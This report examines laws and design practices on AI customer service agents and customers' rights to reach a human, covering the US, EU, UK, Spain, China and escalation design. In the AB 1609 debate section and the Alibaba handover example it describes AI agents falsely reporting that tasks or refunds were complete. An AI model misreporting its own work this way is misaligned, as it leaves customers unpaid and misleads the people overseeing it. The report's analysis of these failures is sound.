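Human review of translations is hard to combine with live conversation. Suppose a Medicaid insurer's voice agent has to tell a Spanish speaker that her coverage will end on 31 May unless she returns a form. If the software writes the message in English and then translates it, a human translator has to check the translation, which nobody can do during a call. If the language model composes the message in Spanish, a lawyer could argue that it didn't translate anything. Nguyen (2026), in *AI In Healthcare Translation And Interpretive Services*, finds that the rules don't clearly include or exclude AI, but concludes that AI can't in practice replace a qualified human where the law requires meaningful access.

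An insurer can avoid much of the uncertainty by having human translators approve fixed messages about denials, deadlines and payments. The voice agent would insert only names, dates and amounts, and would transfer other critical questions to bilingual staff or an interpreter. Nguyen describes a December 2024 HHS letter that allows, in an emergency, the human review to happen afterwards, as soon as practicable, but an ordinary billing call wouldn't count as an emergency.

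This rule comes closer than any other in this field to requiring a human agent, but it gives the patient a right only to a human interpreter. An insurer could in theory have an interpreter translate between her and an English-speaking AI agent, although paying a bilingual employee to answer her would be simpler.

### What has changed since 2025

In March 2025 an executive order made English the official language of the United States and revoked an order from 2000 that had told federal agencies to improve access for people with limited English. The Justice Department's *Implementation of Executive Order No. 14,224* (2025), a memo from the Attorney General, encouraged agencies to consider English-only services where the law allows and to use AI and machine translation for services they still offer in other languages. The memo gave little detail about how to do this, and the government's own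 guide to translation technology advises keeping a human translator involved, according to Nextgov's *Justice pushes agencies to use AI-assisted translations, when offering them at all* (2025). The department also took its language-access website offline, according to its notice *Limited English Proficiency* (2025).

The order and the memo bind federal agencies and don't alter the duties of hospitals, states and others that receive federal money, as the National Health Law Program's *Language Access is Mission Critical… and Still the Law* explains. Later changes did affect those organisations.

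The older Title VI regulations banned disparate impact, meaning policies that harm one group much more than others, whatever their purpose. Under them, if a state agency's voice agent completed far fewer calls in Korean than in English, a federal regulator could ask the state to justify the gap. DOJ (2025) removed these provisions from its own regulations in December 2025 and will no longer investigate such claims, according to Hartz, Henthorne and colleagues' *DOJ Eliminates Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VI* (2025). The Department of Transportation has also removed its provisions. HHS did so in July 2026 through a rule that took effect immediately and without public comment, according to LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026). The Department of Homeland Security withdrew its language guidance the same month, according to AILA's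 *DHS Notice of Rescission of 2011 Limited English Proficiency Guidance* (2026).

DOJ argues that Title VI prohibits only intentional discrimination and that language isn't the same thing as national origin. The Supreme Court's decision in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) supports the first point. The second is less settled, and a footnote in the memo cites courts that saw a close connection between language and national origin. Whether or not DOJ is right, the practical effect is large, because *Sandoval* had already stopped individuals from suing over disparate impact under Title VI. That left enforcement to the agencies, which have now given it up. Companies seldom intend their voice agents to fail Korean speakers, so a rule limited to intentional discrimination will rarely apply when one does.

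Section 1557 has held up better because it requires meaningful access directly, without relying on the Title VI regulations. A court struck down parts of its 2024 regulations that concern gender identity, but HHS (2026) confirmed in June that the other provisions remain in force. The federal Medicaid rules for Florida's phone line therefore still require timely help for Spanish speakers, though test callers found long waits.

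### The European Accessibility Act

The European Accessibility Act, a directive that each EU country puts into its own law, has applied to services since 28 June 2025. It covers consumer banking, online shopping, phone and internet services, e-books, and parts of passenger transport such as ticketing websites and apps. Service companies with fewer than ten staff and no more than €2 million in turnover or assets are exempt, and contracts signed before the start date can run unchanged until June 2030 at the latest. CX Network's claim that the act applies to every business operating in the EU is too broad. A separate directive from 2016 covers the websites and apps of public bodies.

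Puri and Dixon note that the act makes no special provision for AI. It requires websites and apps to be perceivable, operable, understandable and robust, which are also the four principles of WCAG. A chat window on a shop's website is part of the website, so a customer must be able to use it with a screen reader.

Under the act, any support services a company offers, such as a help desk or call centre, must provide information about the accessibility of the company's service and its compatibility with assistive technology, using accessible means of communication. The act doesn't require companies to offer support or to have people provide it. It also may not cover a call to dispute a refund, which isn't obviously a request for information about accessibility. A customer who can't use a retailer's chat window therefore has a clearer claim than one who can't use its voice agent.

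The technical standard EN 301 549 fills part of this gap. For websites, the 2021 version adopts WCAG 2.1 AA. For phone systems that include IVR, it requires a way to get the same information and complete the same tasks without hearing or speech. It also requires support services to meet the communication needs of disabled people, either directly or by referring them elsewhere. A company could meet all these requirements with a text-based AI agent that can do everything its voice agent can.

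Private companies don't have to follow EN 301 549, but a company that follows a standard the EU has formally recognised for a particular law is presumed to comply with that law. The EU recognised the 2021 version for public bodies' websites, and the European standards organisations then began revising it for the Accessibility Act. Buyers should name the current version in the contract and ask the supplier to demonstrate the non-voice route on the phone system itself.

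The first disputes concerned shopping. In July 2025, French disability associations sent formal notices to four grocery chains, including Carrefour and Auchan, about inaccessible websites and apps. Many companies are still unprepared. In a 2026 CX Network survey of its members, 47% said they had adapted their digital services to the new accessibility rules in Europe and the US, 22% said they hadn't, and about a third didn't know. The respondents were customer service professionals who chose to take part, so companies in general may be further behind.

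### The Equality Act in the United Kingdom

The Equality Act 2010 applies in England, Wales and Scotland, and Northern Ireland has similar duties under an older law. When the way a service works puts disabled people at a substantial disadvantage, meaning more than a minor one, the provider must take reasonable steps to remove that disadvantage. These can include changing a practice or providing an auxiliary aid or service, at no charge to the customer.

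Service providers have an anticipatory duty, which means they must plan for what disabled people in general will need instead of waiting for someone to ask. A British bank should therefore work out how callers who are deaf, stammer or have dementia will manage before it replaces its phone staff with a voice agent. The bank would need to allow longer pauses, provide a working route for Relay UK (the national relay service) and offer a way to get help without speaking. Tests with callers from these groups would be the natural evidence that it had done so.

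Many firms seem ill-prepared to produce such evidence. In an ArvatoConnect survey of 1,000 senior decision-makers in UK financial services, reported by CX Network, 32% didn't know how to test AI tools on situations involving vulnerable customers before launch, and 33% didn't know who should be accountable for the outcome. These figures don't measure breaches of the law, because "vulnerable" is a wider category than "disabled", and ArvatoConnect, an outsourcing company, has a commercial interest because it sells customer service. But a firm that doesn't know how to test its AI agent will struggle to show that it thought ahead.

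The act can require a human alternative if providing one is a reasonable step. Courts consider the cost, the provider's resources and whether the step would work. A large bank that employs thousands of agents would struggle to argue that it couldn't transfer a caller with dementia to one of them. A small online shop with no phone line might comply by answering emails.

*Royal Bank of Scotland v Allen* (2009), decided under the earlier disability law, is the nearest precedent. David Allen, a wheelchair user, couldn't get into his bank's main branch in Sheffield, and the bank offered him internet and phone banking instead. The Court of Appeal upheld an order to install a lift. A company that still serves other customers in person can't assume that a remote channel is good enough for disabled customers. The case is less useful to a customer whose bank has ended human service for everyone, because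 she would have to show that the closure itself disadvantages disabled people and that keeping some staff is reasonable.

### Age and literacy

Older customers get most of their legal protection through disability law. Hearing loss, poor sight and dementia can all count as disabilities, so an 80-year-old who can't hear a voice agent usually has the same rights as a deaf 30-year-old. Those rights usually don't extend to older customers who are in good health but have never used an app.

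US age discrimination laws cover few phone or chat services. The Age Discrimination Act of 1975 applies to programmes that receive federal money, and section 1557 bans age discrimination in health programmes, as LeadingAge's *HHS No Longer Enforcing Prohibition Against Gender Identity Discrimination* (2026) mentions. EU law bans age discrimination at work but has no equivalent for services. In Britain, an adult can claim indirect age discrimination if a company's practice, such as offering support only through an app, puts her age group at a particular disadvantage. The company can defend the practice as a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. British courts have held in employment cases that a wish to save money isn't enough by itself, so the lower cost of an AI agent would be a weak defence.

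The same part of the British act covers race, including national origin, so a customer with limited English could bring a similar claim. EU law on ethnic discrimination also covers services, but a shared language doesn't automatically make people an ethnic group. Unlike section 1557, neither law specifies what language help a company must provide.

The law gives almost no protection for poor literacy itself. Someone with dyslexia may count as disabled, but a woman who reads poorly because she left school at 12 doesn't, even if neither can understand the same 300-word reply. WCAG's criterion on reading level is part of AAA, its highest conformance level, which neither the US rule nor EN 301 549 requires. The Plain Writing Act of 2010 requires US federal agencies to write clearly, but nobody can sue them when they don't.

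Banking is the main exception. Under the European Accessibility Act, consumer banking information must be no harder to read than B2, the upper-intermediate level on the European scale for language learners. This rules out the most difficult legal prose, but many adults who read poorly would still struggle with B2 text. In the UK, the Financial Conduct Authority requires financial firms to communicate in ways their customers can understand, and its guidance lists poor literacy among the causes of vulnerability. Banks can apply both rules to an AI agent fairly easily by setting a reading level for its replies and checking whether testers understand them.

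Most of these laws also depend on someone complaining. Customers with limited English and little schooling have the weakest rights in the table below, and they are also among the least likely to complain.

| User difference | United States | European Union | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disability | Strong: the ADA covers businesses and state and local government, and section 504 covers recipients of federal money. Relay calls must work. A person is required only if nothing else is effective. | Strong for websites and apps in the listed services, less clear for phone support. A non-voice route can be automated. | Strong: providers must plan ahead, and a human agent can be a reasonable adjustment. |
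| Language | Strong in health care, where patients can have a qualified interpreter. Weaker elsewhere with federal money, and mostly absent for private business. | Possible claims of ethnic discrimination, but no general duty to offer other languages. | Possible claims of indirect race discrimination, but no set standard of language help. |
| Age | Mainly through disability law, plus programmes with federal money. | Mainly through disability law. | Through disability law and indirect age discrimination, which a company can justify. |
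| Literacy | Almost none, unless a disability such as dyslexia is the cause. | A limit on difficulty in consumer banking. | A duty on financial firms to make themselves understood. |

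## Legal rights to reach a human

Disability and language laws protect particular groups of customers, while newer laws give customers in general a right to a human agent. California and Spain have such laws, and New York City has proposed a rule. The European Union has a narrower right, and China gives older phone customers a direct line.

| | California | New York City (proposed) | European Union | Spain | China |
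|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Businesses with over $500 million in revenue | Any business using automated service in the city | Sellers of financial services online or by phone | Utilities, transport, telecoms and other large companies | Phone customers aged 65 and over |
| What triggers the right | A request | A request, and possibly a failure by the automated system | A request | A request | The customer's recorded age |
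| Time limit | 15 minutes, or an appointment within one business day | "Reasonable and timely" | None | Three minutes on average for 95% of calls | None, but calls skip the menu |
| Must the human be able to solve the problem? | No | No | Must be able to explain the contract | Staff need suitable training | Not specified |
| Records | None | Counts of contacts that ended without a single-step transfer to a person, and of repeat contacts | None | Audits of service quality | Left to the ministry |
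| Penalties | Up to $5,000, then up to $10,000 | $525, $1,050, then $3,500 | Set by each country | Up to €100,000 | Left to the ministry |

### California's AB 1609

Rick Chavez Zbur, a Democrat in the California Assembly, introduced AB 1609 in January 2026. A district of the Communications Workers of America, a union, sponsored the bill. The governor signed it on 28 September, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

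The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), covers any business with more than $500 million in annual nationwide revenue. During business hours, every customer service channel must give customers a simple way to ask for a person, such as a menu option or a spoken request. The company must then make a good-faith effort either to connect the customer within 15 minutes or to give her an appointment within one business day. Pharmacies can call back within one business hour instead.

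The company seems free to choose between connecting a customer at once and booking an appointment, so it could comply by always booking appointments. A customer who asks for a human at 4 pm on a Friday could wait until 4 pm on Monday. Once she reaches a human agent, the company must try not to keep her on hold for more than 15 minutes at a time, or an hour in total.

Business hours are the hours when the company normally runs customer service. The definition includes ten hours a day, five days a week, or eight hours a day, seven days a week, apparently as a minimum. A customer whose bank card stops working at 9 pm may therefore be able to reach only the AI agent until morning.

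The law also leaves out many of the services where a failed contact does the most harm:

- Public bodies aren't businesses, so it wouldn't apply to a phone line like Florida Medicaid's or the Social Security Administration's.
- Hospitals are exempt, even for billing and appointments.
- Consumer reporting agencies, which keep people's credit records, are exempt.
- Phone and water services are exempt if they comply with the state utility regulator's own service rules. The customer with the $45 router charge might have to rely on those rules instead.
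- Free services are exempt, including the free version of a paid service.

The law identifies Californian customers by their account address, so it may exclude people without an account. The person without an account who wrote to the CFPB about a mistaken debt notice might have no right to a human agent under this law either.

Under the law, a company that had no phone line on 1 January 2027 doesn't have to open one, provided customers can promptly reach a person another way. The June version of the bill used 1 January 2026. The later date gave companies three months after the signing to close their phone lines and still qualify for the exemption. A company could then limit human help to written chat, which is no use to a customer who can't read or type well.

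The law doesn't require the person who answers to be able to solve the problem. It defines a "customer service agent" as any human who provides customer service for the company, including a contractor, so an agent who can't issue refunds and tells the customer to try the website satisfies the 15-minute limit. The business coalition that opposed the bill asked legislators in June to clarify whether the agent must have the right skills, but the final text doesn't settle this.

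### From five minutes to one business day

CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026) sets out each version of the bill, and most of its promises became weaker along the way.

| | March 2026 | April 2026 | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a person | Within 5 minutes | Good-faith effort, 15 minutes | Good-faith effort, 15 minutes or an appointment |
| Time on hold | 5 minutes at once, 10 in total | Good-faith effort, 15 minutes at once, an hour in total | Same as April |
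| Hours | 8 am to 6 pm every day | The company's normal ten-hour day | The company's customer service hours |
| Who chooses an appointment | Not mentioned | The customer | Apparently the company |
| Estimate of the wait, and choice of phone, text or email | Not required | Required | Not required |
| Phone line | Required, even of online sellers | Not required | Not required |
| Maximum fine | $10,000 per violation, after a pattern of violations | $10,000 per violation | $5,000, then $10,000 |

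The appointment option changed most. In April, the customer could choose between the next free agent and a later time. By late June, offering an appointment had become an alternative way for the company to comply. The June bill also required the way to reach a person to be "clear and conspicuous", but the final law requires only that it be simple. A phone system that transfers anyone who says "representative" might comply even if it never tells callers about this option.

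The bill became stricter. A prosecutor no longer has to show a pattern of violations, and the law now covers large companies whether or not they use a chatbot, so a retailer that keeps callers in a long queue can break it too.

Enforcement will be difficult. Only public prosecutors can sue. A company meets the good-faith standard if it uses "commercially reasonable and practicable standards" designed to achieve compliance, so missing the 15-minute limit is not in itself a violation. Emergencies, outages and events outside its control also excuse a company. The law doesn't specify whether each failed call is a separate violation. If it is, fines for 1,000 failed calls could reach almost $10 million. If a whole month of poor service counts as one violation, the maximum fine is 0.002% of the revenue of the smallest company covered.

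The law doesn't require companies to keep records either, although the version introduced in January envisaged mechanisms to track compliance. The Reason Foundation, a free-market think tank, objected in *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) that the Attorney General would have to prove violations from consumer complaints alone. That is partly overstated, because phone systems usually log wait times and prosecutors can demand the logs. But if a voice agent mishears "I need a person" and the caller hangs up, the log may show a short call that stayed in the automated system, with no request for a human.

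### New York City's proposed rule

On 20 October 2026 New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection proposed a rule on automated customer service. It would apply to any company doing business in the city whose customer service system communicates entirely or almost entirely through technology, according to *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots* (Sundaram, 2026). According to Ashurst Perkins Coie's *New York City proposes rules for automated customer service*, the rule would cover phone menus as well as AI chatbots, and customers would have to be told at the start that they aren't dealing with a person.

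Unlike California's law, the proposal sets standards for the automated service itself. The system would have to provide help in a "reasonable and timely manner". It couldn't keep sending customers to menus that don't answer their question, or give irrelevant or incorrect replies. A wrong answer about a refund could therefore break the rule even if the customer never asks to speak to a person.

New York City's proposed law would also require businesses to offer a simple way to reach a human representative (Davy, 2026, *Alexei Klestoff on Proposed NYC Customer Service Chatbot Law*). If a business didn't, the city would presume that it was acting deceptively and unconscionably, and the business would have to prove otherwise, according to Chatbots Behaving Badly's *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped*. In California, by contrast, a prosecutor has to show that the company broke the law.

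The record-keeping requirement may be the most useful part of the proposal. Businesses would have to count the interactions that ended without a single-step transfer to a person, and those with customers who had already used the system in the previous 72 hours. If the router customer uses the chat on Monday, calls the voice agent on Tuesday and tries the chat again on Thursday morning, a containment report would show three contacts handled without staff. The new count would show that two of them were repeat contacts.

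The count still misses some failures. If the voice agent falsely tells her on Thursday that the refund is on its way, she won't find out until her next bill, weeks after the 72 hours have passed. It also leaves out customers who give up after one attempt. Some repeat contacts will be about something new, so the figure is more useful for comparing months or groups than as a failure rate. Chatbots Behaving Badly adds that the logs would show which customers reached a person and which only joined a queue, but not whether the person fixed the problem.

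Fines would be $525 for a first violation, $1,050 for a second and $3,500 for each one after that. The city already has some power in this area and has sued CarGurus, a car-shopping website, partly over a chatbot it considers misleading, according to Newsroom America's *NYC's "Click-to-Cancel" Rule Takes Effect as DCWP Unveils Complaint Portal* (2026). The details may change, since the comment period runs into December 2026. Companies would have a transition period after the rule takes effect. City officials described the proposal as the first of its kind in the country, though California's governor had signed AB 1609 three weeks earlier.

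Two US senators proposed a bill in 2025 that would require call centres to disclose their use of AI and to transfer customers to a US call centre on request. The bill has not passed, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee.

### The European Union and Spain

EU law gives customers no general right to a human agent. The closest provision is in Directive 2023/2673, on financial services sold at a distance, which EU countries had to apply from 19 June 2026. When a company sells a loan or an insurance policy using online tools such as a chatbot or automated advice, the customer can ask for a human before signing the contract and, in justified cases, afterwards. The human must use the same language as the information the customer received before signing.

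Reports in July 2026 of a new European right to reach a human most likely refer to this directive, which had begun to apply a few weeks earlier. They may instead refer to the planned EU regulation on payment services, which would require payment companies to offer human support as well as chatbots. Negotiators reached a provisional agreement on that regulation in November 2025.

The directive helps a customer who doesn't understand what she is about to sign, but someone disputing a fee two years later would have to argue that hers is a justified case. Data protection law adds a right to human intervention when software alone makes a decision with legal or similarly serious effects, such as refusing a loan, though a $45 router fee is unlikely to qualify.

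Spain goes much further. Its Law 10/2025 on customer service took effect at the end of December 2025 and gave companies a year to adapt. It covers basic services such as energy, water, transport and telecoms, along with large companies in other industries. Companies can't rely on automated systems alone, and a customer who asks for a person must get one. When callers ask for a person, companies must answer 95% of the calls within three minutes on average. They also have 15 working days to resolve most complaints.

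A company can meet a 95% target while failing every caller to a Catalan line that takes 5% of its calls. The 80% rule for Medicare interpreters can hide a group in the same way. Large companies must serve customers in Catalan, Basque or Galician in the regions where these are official languages, but a Moroccan or Romanian immigrant who speaks little Spanish has no similar right to service in their own language.

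### China's direct line for older customers

China's three state-owned phone companies connect customers aged 65 and over directly to a human agent when they call customer service. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology told them to do so in 2021 as part of a government campaign to help older people cope with digital services. The need had become urgent in the pandemic, when people needed a smartphone code to enter many public places.

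China's guarantee for phone customers is the clearest right to reach a human based on age, and customers don't have to request it. Chinese phone companies must verify a customer's identity before activating a number, so they know her date of birth. When she calls, the system can look up her number and skip the menu. She doesn't need to know that the right exists, remember which key to press, or speak clearly enough for software to understand her.

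Age is only a rough guide to who needs help. A retired engineer who is good with apps gets a human agent, while a 40-year-old with a severe stammer gets the automated menu. The system can also get a customer's age wrong. A mother whose son registered her phone in his own name would look like a younger customer and lose the protection entirely, which is more harmful than giving the engineer a human agent. Companies could reduce the number of people wrongly left out by letting anyone register for the direct line. The rule also covers only phone companies, so the mother may still face an automated system when she calls her bank.

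### Arguments for and against a mandate

The California Chamber of Commerce led a coalition of trade groups against AB 1609. In its April letter to legislators, CalChamber (2026) argued that the five-minute version of the bill would require hundreds or thousands of extra call-centre staff. It offered no estimate of the cost, and neither did the bill's supporters.

The opponents' strongest argument is that demand fluctuates. An airline might have 40 customers ask for a person in an ordinary 15 minutes and 400 in the same time during a storm. If it has to connect everyone within a few minutes, it needs staff for the storm who have little to do on other days. The Reason Foundation pointed out that absorbing such peaks is one of the main reasons companies use chatbots. The number of staff needed to meet a time limit depends on when calls arrive and how long they last, but a strict limit for every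 caller is expensive.

The final law mostly resolves this objection. A company can spread a rush over the next business day by booking appointments, and it is excused in emergencies. But appointments shift the burden to the customer, who has to be free, near a working phone and, if she needs a relative to interpret, with that relative. For an older woman whose daughter interprets for her but works on weekdays, an appointment at 11 am the next day may be no better than a long queue.

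The coalition also warned that time limits would make agents hurry, even on calls about a dead relative's pension, where they have to check documents carefully to prevent fraud. It added that language barriers and unclear requests lengthen calls. They do, and this is a concern for people with limited English, since a manager who has to shorten queues may push agents to end their calls quickly. However, the law limits how long customers wait, not how long they talk, so an agent can spend an hour on a difficult call, and the pressure to hurry comes from having too few agents.

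In a second letter, in June, CalChamber (2026) asked that customers have a right to a person only after an automated system has tried and failed to help them. This would spare staff many simple questions. But AI agents often report success when they haven't finished the task, and the proposal would let the company decide when its own system had failed. The final law leaves that decision to the customer.

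Internet Works, a trade group for online companies, made a different objection, which the Senate Judiciary Committee quoted. The group argued that offering an AI chatbot to even a few users could oblige a company to provide human support to all its users, so companies would fall back on help pages and forums. This would be a serious flaw if using a chatbot created the duty, but the final law applies to large companies with or without one, and it exempts free services.

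The Reason Foundation proposed instead judging companies by whether customers get their problems solved, by either a person or software. The proposal has merit because a company can meet a time limit by having a person answer in two minutes, even if that person can't help. An AI agent that refunds the $45 in one minute does more for the customer. But to measure whether problems were solved, regulators would need the kind of records that the foundation complained were missing from the bill, checked against customers' accounts and separated by group. Until regulators have such records, the right to reach a person at least gives customers some recourse when a company wrongly believes it has helped them.

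Supporters replied that AB 1609 allows companies to keep their automation. The Office of Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur (2026) described the bill as a balance between automation and access to a human. The Communications Workers argued that unresolved problems can put people's health and jobs at risk, and also wanted to protect their members' work. These aims overlap only in part, because a company can comply by using contractors in another country. In New York, the city drew on research by Columbia Law School and an advocacy group for people in debt, according to Protect Borrowers' *NYC Proposes Rule Banning AI Chatbot Abuses* (2026).

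The Senate Judiciary Committee cited a 2024 survey of 594 consumers as evidence that people dislike chatbots. In it, 81% of respondents said they would rather wait at least a minute for a person than use an AI assistant immediately. Only 16% of that group, or about 13% of all respondents, would wait 11 minutes or more. People with a serious problem would probably wait longer than they said, but many who ask for a person may still hang up well before the 15-minute limit, without the company having broken any rule.

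The groups listed as supporting the California bill are mostly unions. One, California State Retirees, represents older people, but none specifically represents disabled people or people with limited English. This may partly explain why legislators argued mainly about minutes and costs, and much less about how a customer asks for a human.

### Customers who can't make the request understood

Under all of these laws except China's, the customer normally has to ask for a human. She needs to know that she can, realise that the AI agent hasn't solved her problem, and ask in a way the system understands. The people who most need a human agent are likely to have trouble with each of these steps.

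A right triggered by a request can still help them a great deal. In the earlier example, the AI agent fails to resolve 12% of the majority's contacts and 45% of the minority's. Suppose 70% of majority customers whose contacts fail ask for a person, and the system recognizes 95% of those requests. Only 50% of minority customers whose contacts fail ask, because more of them don't know they can or don't notice the failure, and the system recognizes 70% of their requests. These percentages are invented.

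| Per 1,000 contacts | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| The AI agent doesn't solve the problem | 120 | 450 |
| The customer asks for a person | 84 | 225 |
| The system understands the request | 80 | 158 |
| The customer never reaches a person | 40 | 292 |

Under this right, about twice as many minority customers as majority customers reach a person. But seven times as many minority customers are left without one, although the AI agent originally failed them less than four times as often. A company that reported only how quickly it answered the requests it recognised would show excellent results for both groups.

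AB 1609 accepts "commonly understood commands, prompts, menu selections, or verbal requests", but it doesn't specify by whom they must be commonly understood. A Vietnamese speaker may ask in Vietnamese on an English line. A voice agent may cut off a man who stammers before he finishes saying "representative". Someone with dementia may keep repeating her problem without ever asking for a person, though a human listener would know she needed one. A caller who has had a stroke might be able to press a key but not speak, so a company that accepts only spoken requests would exclude him, even if the law allows it to choose one method.

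Some of these customers could use disability law, and AB 1609 leaves those rights intact. But they would have to complain after the service has failed, and disability law doesn't help a person whose only difficulty is with English or reading.

Legislators could deal with much of this by changing the trigger. They could treat certain events as a request for a human, such as two failed attempts to prove identity, a long silence, or a third contact about the same problem. CMS set a precedent by advising Medicare insurers to connect callers who press nothing to a person. New York's rule might move in this direction. *Mamdani takes on AI chatbot 'doom loops' in New York* (Gold, 2026) describes it as requiring businesses to connect people to a human quickly if a chatbot can't fulfil their requests, which depends more on the chatbot's failure than on what the customer says. Such a trigger would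 help callers who can't find the right word to ask for a human, but it would also send some people to staff unnecessarily and miss cases where everyone wrongly believed the task was complete.

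## Designing and staffing escalation so that it works

A company that promises customers access to a person has to decide when the AI agent should transfer a customer, how customers can request a transfer, what information to pass on, and what the person who answers is allowed to do. It also has to schedule enough staff to answer. A mistake in any of these can break the promise for some customers even if escalation works well for the rest.

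### When to hand over

Companies have five main triggers to choose from.

| Trigger | Whom it helps | Whom it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The customer asks | Anyone who knows she can ask and whom the system understands | People who don't know, or whose request the system mishears |
| A set number of failed attempts | People who keep trying | People who hang up after the first failure, or who believe a false completion |
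| Failed identification | People with strong accents or slurred speech, and people without an account | People whom the system mistakes for someone else |
| Signs of distress | People who show anger in words the software can pick up | People who go quiet or apologise |
| The customer chooses a person at the start | People who already know the AI agent doesn't work for them | People who have never tried it |

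These triggers miss different people, so a company should use all of them. Counting failures has the advantage that the company doesn't have to know who belongs to which group. In the earlier example, a speech recogniser gets a ten-character account number right on the first try for 82% of one group and 35% of another. If each try has the same chance of success, 3% of the first group and 42% of the second would fail twice in a row, so a two-failure rule would send a much larger share of the second group to staff.

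The count of failed attempts should run through the whole call. If it restarts at each question, a caller can fail once on her name, once on her account number and once on her date of birth without the count ever reaching two. The count should also carry over if she calls back the same day.

Leaving the decision to escalate to the language model's judgment is riskier. *PersonaChatBench* (2026) tested 20 models with simulated customers of different temperaments. When the agent could hand the customer over to staff, it did so in 3.8% of conversations with a neutral customer and in 31.2% with one who kept talking after the agent announced its decision. The graders marked 152 of those 179 handovers as the wrong ending. Other callers wait longer while staff deal with these mistaken handovers.

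Another simulated customer, by contrast, doubted herself and withdrew correct statements, as a real customer might by saying "maybe I never sent the router back". The agent needed to check the record and tell her what it showed. It did so in 86% of conversations where the company's policy required the check, and in 26% of the others. None of the five triggers would catch this customer, because she hasn't asked for anything, failed at anything or become angry. Requiring the agent to check the record before accepting a correction would help her more than a transfer.

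### Asking for a person without speech

A caller who asks a voice agent for a person has to be understood by the same speech recogniser that is already failing them. If it misheard their account number, it may also mishear "representative". This is the central weakness of escalation on request by phone, and better wording of the promise won't fix it. The earlier illustration assumed that the system understood 70% of the minority's requests for a person. Among callers whose problem went unsolved because the system misheard them, the share could be much lower.

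Callers therefore need a way to ask for a person that doesn't depend on speech recognition. W3C's *Voice Systems and Conversational Interfaces* (2026), a draft by a group that works on cognitive disabilities, recommends reserving one digit, normally 0, that transfers the caller to a person instead of giving out another number to call. W3C's *Let Users Avoid Navigating Voice Menus* advises making this the first option in every menu, so that nobody has to remember it while listening to the others. According to the draft, researchers have tested these ideas mostly on the general population and only some of them with disabled people. Still, they cost little and are unlikely to make anyone's call harder.

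When a caller to a voice agent presses 0, the phone software should start the transfer to a person before the language model receives anything. Otherwise the model may treat the keypress as another message and reply with an offer to help. The software should do the same for a short list of words, such as "agent" and "person", in every language the company's customers commonly speak.

A keypad option doesn't help callers who can neither speak clearly nor press a key. People who use a device to speak for them need longer to answer than most systems allow. Silence or repeated unintelligible speech should connect all of these callers to a person. The speaker in W3C's *Applying Trust, Scale, and Usability Factors to Standardize Voice Agent Web Integration* (2026), a recorded talk about the draft, gave the general rule that speech should never be the only way to move forward.

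The offer of a person also has to come early. About 42% of the respondents who stutter in a survey by Toyin and colleagues used no voice-based AI tools. Callers like these may hang up as soon as they hear an automated voice, before the system has any failure to count. An opening such as "To talk to a person, press 0 at any time" reaches them in the first few seconds. If they hang up anyway, a text message offering a callback or a written chat gives them another way to get help, provided their number can receive texts.

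Written chat doesn't depend on speech recognition, but the option to reach a person can still be hard to find. A "Talk to a person" button should stay on the screen throughout, with a label that a screen reader can announce. W3C also advises against making people fill in long forms before they get help. Such a form would stop a customer who couldn't get help from the chat because she has difficulty writing.

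### What the person receives and may do

When an AI agent hands a customer over to a human, the details of her case should go with her. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the minimum a handover needs: the original request word for word, what the agent has done and failed to do, why it is handing over, the exact state of the task, and a next step that the system labels as a suggestion. In customer service, the company should also pass on whether the customer has already proved her identity, which language she prefers, and what accommodations she needs, such as extra time to answer or a relay operator.

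According to *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026), Microsoft's Copilot Studio and Salesforce's Agentforce pass on the conversation history to the employee who takes over, while Intercom's Fin can add an AI-written summary. The documentation for these products doesn't describe any check that the employee has understood the case. An employee with three chats open may skim the summary, or skip it and ask the customer to start again.

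A summary can also repeat the original error. If the speech recogniser heard "fifty" when the customer said "fifteen", the employee will read the wrong amount and have no reason to doubt it. A word-for-word transcript would contain the same mistake. The employee needs to be able to play back the recording, and should begin by confirming the problem with the customer in a sentence, as an AI agent can do before it acts. This also shows the customer that she won't have to tell the story again.

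That opening sentence also shows her that she has reached a human being. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent* summarises a year-long field experiment by Shunyuan Zhang and Das Narayandas with 138 agents and over 250,000 conversations. Suggested replies from AI made the agents 22% faster. But customers who had just come from a failed chatbot suspected that very quick replies came from another bot, and a longer delay improved their mood. A sentence about the customer's own case can give the same reassurance without deliberately slowing staff down.

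Some customers' needs will still matter the next time they call. In *Delivering good outcomes for customers in vulnerable circumstances* (2025), the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) praised firms that kept a central record of customers' circumstances so that they didn't have to repeat sensitive details to each department. The FCA also said that better firms gave frontline staff the power to act and a clear way to refer people to specialists.

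That power matters more than anything in the file. An example transcript from Alibaba shows a customer who had paid 653 for a product and received a refund of 598. The AI agent told him that the refund had gone through and there was no issue. The worker who took over found that the refund had left out a service fee, and paid him the rest. If she could only have seen the same screen and read out the same policy, the handover would only have made the chat longer. Similarly, Zhang and Narayandas found that AI suggestions barely improved customers' mood in repeat complaints, because the cause was a recurring fault, such as failed deliveries, that no message could repair.

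The company therefore has to let staff who take escalated contacts do more than the AI agent can. They should be able to refund any ordinary fee, reverse a wrong action, stop a late charge while they investigate, and accept another proof of identity when the usual one has failed. Fraudsters also claim that the automated check doesn't work for them, so staff need to verify the caller another way, such as by ringing back the number on the account or asking about recent bills. According to W3C's draft, staff also often send people back into the automated system they have just failed to use, a mistake that is easy to prevent.

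### What happened when workers rescued an AI agent

The best evidence on human takeover comes from an experiment that Alibaba ran in August 2024 on Taobao, its Chinese shopping site. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) analysed the experiment, which covered 647 customer service workers and 680,676 written chats, in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*. Alibaba randomly chose 302 of the workers to supervise an AI agent from 15 to 31 August, while the other 345 went on answering every chat themselves. Data from the first two weeks of August provided a baseline for both groups.

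The AI agent took only standard problems, which made up 5.8% of all chats. It worked out the issue, asked questions and carried out the solution. A worker watched each of these chats while handling her own, and could step in at any time. Two monitoring programs also handed the chat to the worker when they detected signs of frustration or a request the AI agent couldn't deal with.

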